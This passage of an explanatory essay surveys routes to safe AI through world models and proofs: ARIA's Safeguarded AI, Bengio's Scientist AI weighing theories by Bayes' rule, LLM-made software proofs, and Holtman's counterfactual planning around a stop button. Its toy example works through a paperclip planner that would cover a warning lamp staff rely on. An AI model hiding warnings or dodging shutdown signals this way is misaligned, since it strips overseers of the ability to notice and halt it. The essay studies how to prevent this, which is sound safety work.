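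In *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's revised thesis of May 2026, Ammann says the programme changed direction because AI had advanced faster than expected and international agreement on using gatekeepers had become less likely. By December 2026, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* funding page was inviting teams to build security software with machine-checked proofs, which a separate team would try to break.

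These changes move the work to an area where modeling is easier. A proof about software can start from a specification because a processor's designers publish rules for what each instruction should do, whereas nobody publishes such rules for a hospital or a city. The changes are not evidence that world models for power grids or medicine are impossible, because ARIA stopped before testing that on the scale it had planned.

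### Keeping several theories

A safety analysis can also avoid committing to one world model. In 2025, Yoshua Bengio, who co-wrote *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, proposed Scientist AI, a system that would have no goals of its own. It would generate many theories that could explain the data, including causal ones, and answer questions by weighing their predictions.

Dalrymple and colleagues describe the underlying method. Bayes' rule gives each theory T a probability after the data D:

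P(T | D) ∝ P(D | T) · P(T).

A theory is more probable if it predicted the data well and was plausible beforehand. Calculating this probability for every theory is impossible in practice, so researchers train a neural network to produce theories in proportion to their probabilities. More training should bring the network closer to the correct distribution, and researchers can encourage it to produce theories that people can read.

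Averaging the two networks' predictions can keep the planner from covering the warning lamp, but the result depends on the system's initial confidence in each causal direction. The 1,000-day record cannot correct that confidence, because both networks predict it equally well. If the system starts with equal confidence in each direction, the average predicted chance of a halt after covering the lamp is about 11%. Covering it would then yield 78.7 paperclips, compared with 80 for leaving it alone, so a planner that used this average would leave it alone. But if the system started with 60% confidence that the lamp causes halts, covering it would yield about 80.4, and the planner would cover it.

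A more cautious planner could reject any action if the theories that predict serious harm from it have a combined probability above some limit. Under the theory that halts light the lamp, covering it deprives the staff of a warning. That theory has a probability of at least 40% in both cases, so a planner with a limit below 40% would leave the lamp alone and could ask for an experiment. This rule need not stop all action when there are millions of theories, because theories that differ in many details may still all predict that closing a valve raises the pressure.

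The protection fails if none of the theories includes the relevant effect. For example, if they all leave out the corridor that the new machine blocks, they will all predict that installing it is safe. People also have to know what the variables in each theory stand for before they can tell whether that theory predicts harm.

### Proof becomes cheaper than modeling

Until recently, proving that a program met its specification took years of expert work. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that the company's model, Claude, proved security properties of the compiled code in 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that had gone undetected for years. RBC-Ukraine, in *Скрытые ошибки в ПО*, adds that Claude turned existing tests into mathematical specifications and that a separate program, Rocq, checked the proofs, so people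 don't have to trust Claude's reasoning to accept the result.

The proofs cover only the listed properties and inputs, for programs that run in a model of Linux. Their conclusions depend on how well that model matches a real computer.

Holtman's counterfactual planning relies on builders to follow a diagram, and easier proofs could strengthen that part of it. Engineers could try to prove that their program always takes its reward function from the signal at the start of the plan, and that only the planner's search can choose an action. The proof would hold for any L, so they would not need to understand a neural network.

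A proof about the program cannot establish that L correctly predicts what happens in a real factory after someone presses the stop button. That takes evidence from the factory or from a good test version of it. Ammann similarly argues that, as computers do more of the proving, trust in verification generally comes to depend on the specifications and assumptions, which people have to examine carefully.

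The table compares the claims that each source of a model can support. In every row, a claim about what an agent will do also requires that the agent use that model to choose its actions.

| Source of the model | What an analysis can claim | What the claim assumes | How to test the assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written rules | The plan meets its specification in the model | The rules include every effect that matters, and each variable stands for the right thing | Compare predictions with reality in situations the planner reaches, and ask outsiders to look for missing effects |
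| Network learned only to predict | Forecasts are accurate while nobody intervenes | The process that produced the data stays the same | Check forecasts against new data; before using the network to plan, also set variables from outside |
| Discovered causal graph | The agent has no incentive to control a variable that lies on no path from its decision to its reward | The learned arrows are causal and none are missing | Repeat the experiments behind the arrows, and also vary pairs of variables with no arrow between them |
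| Neural model | The plan's predicted value is within γε/(1 − γ)² of its true value | The error is at most ε in every state and action | Recreate the situations in the plan, add off-policy actions, and search for plans that exploit errors |
| Fixed outer structure with learned parts | The reward does not depend on a signal that the designer has disconnected, whatever L predicts | The program matches the diagram, and nothing else selects actions | Prove properties of the code; for a button inside the learned state, also test L's predictions after a press |
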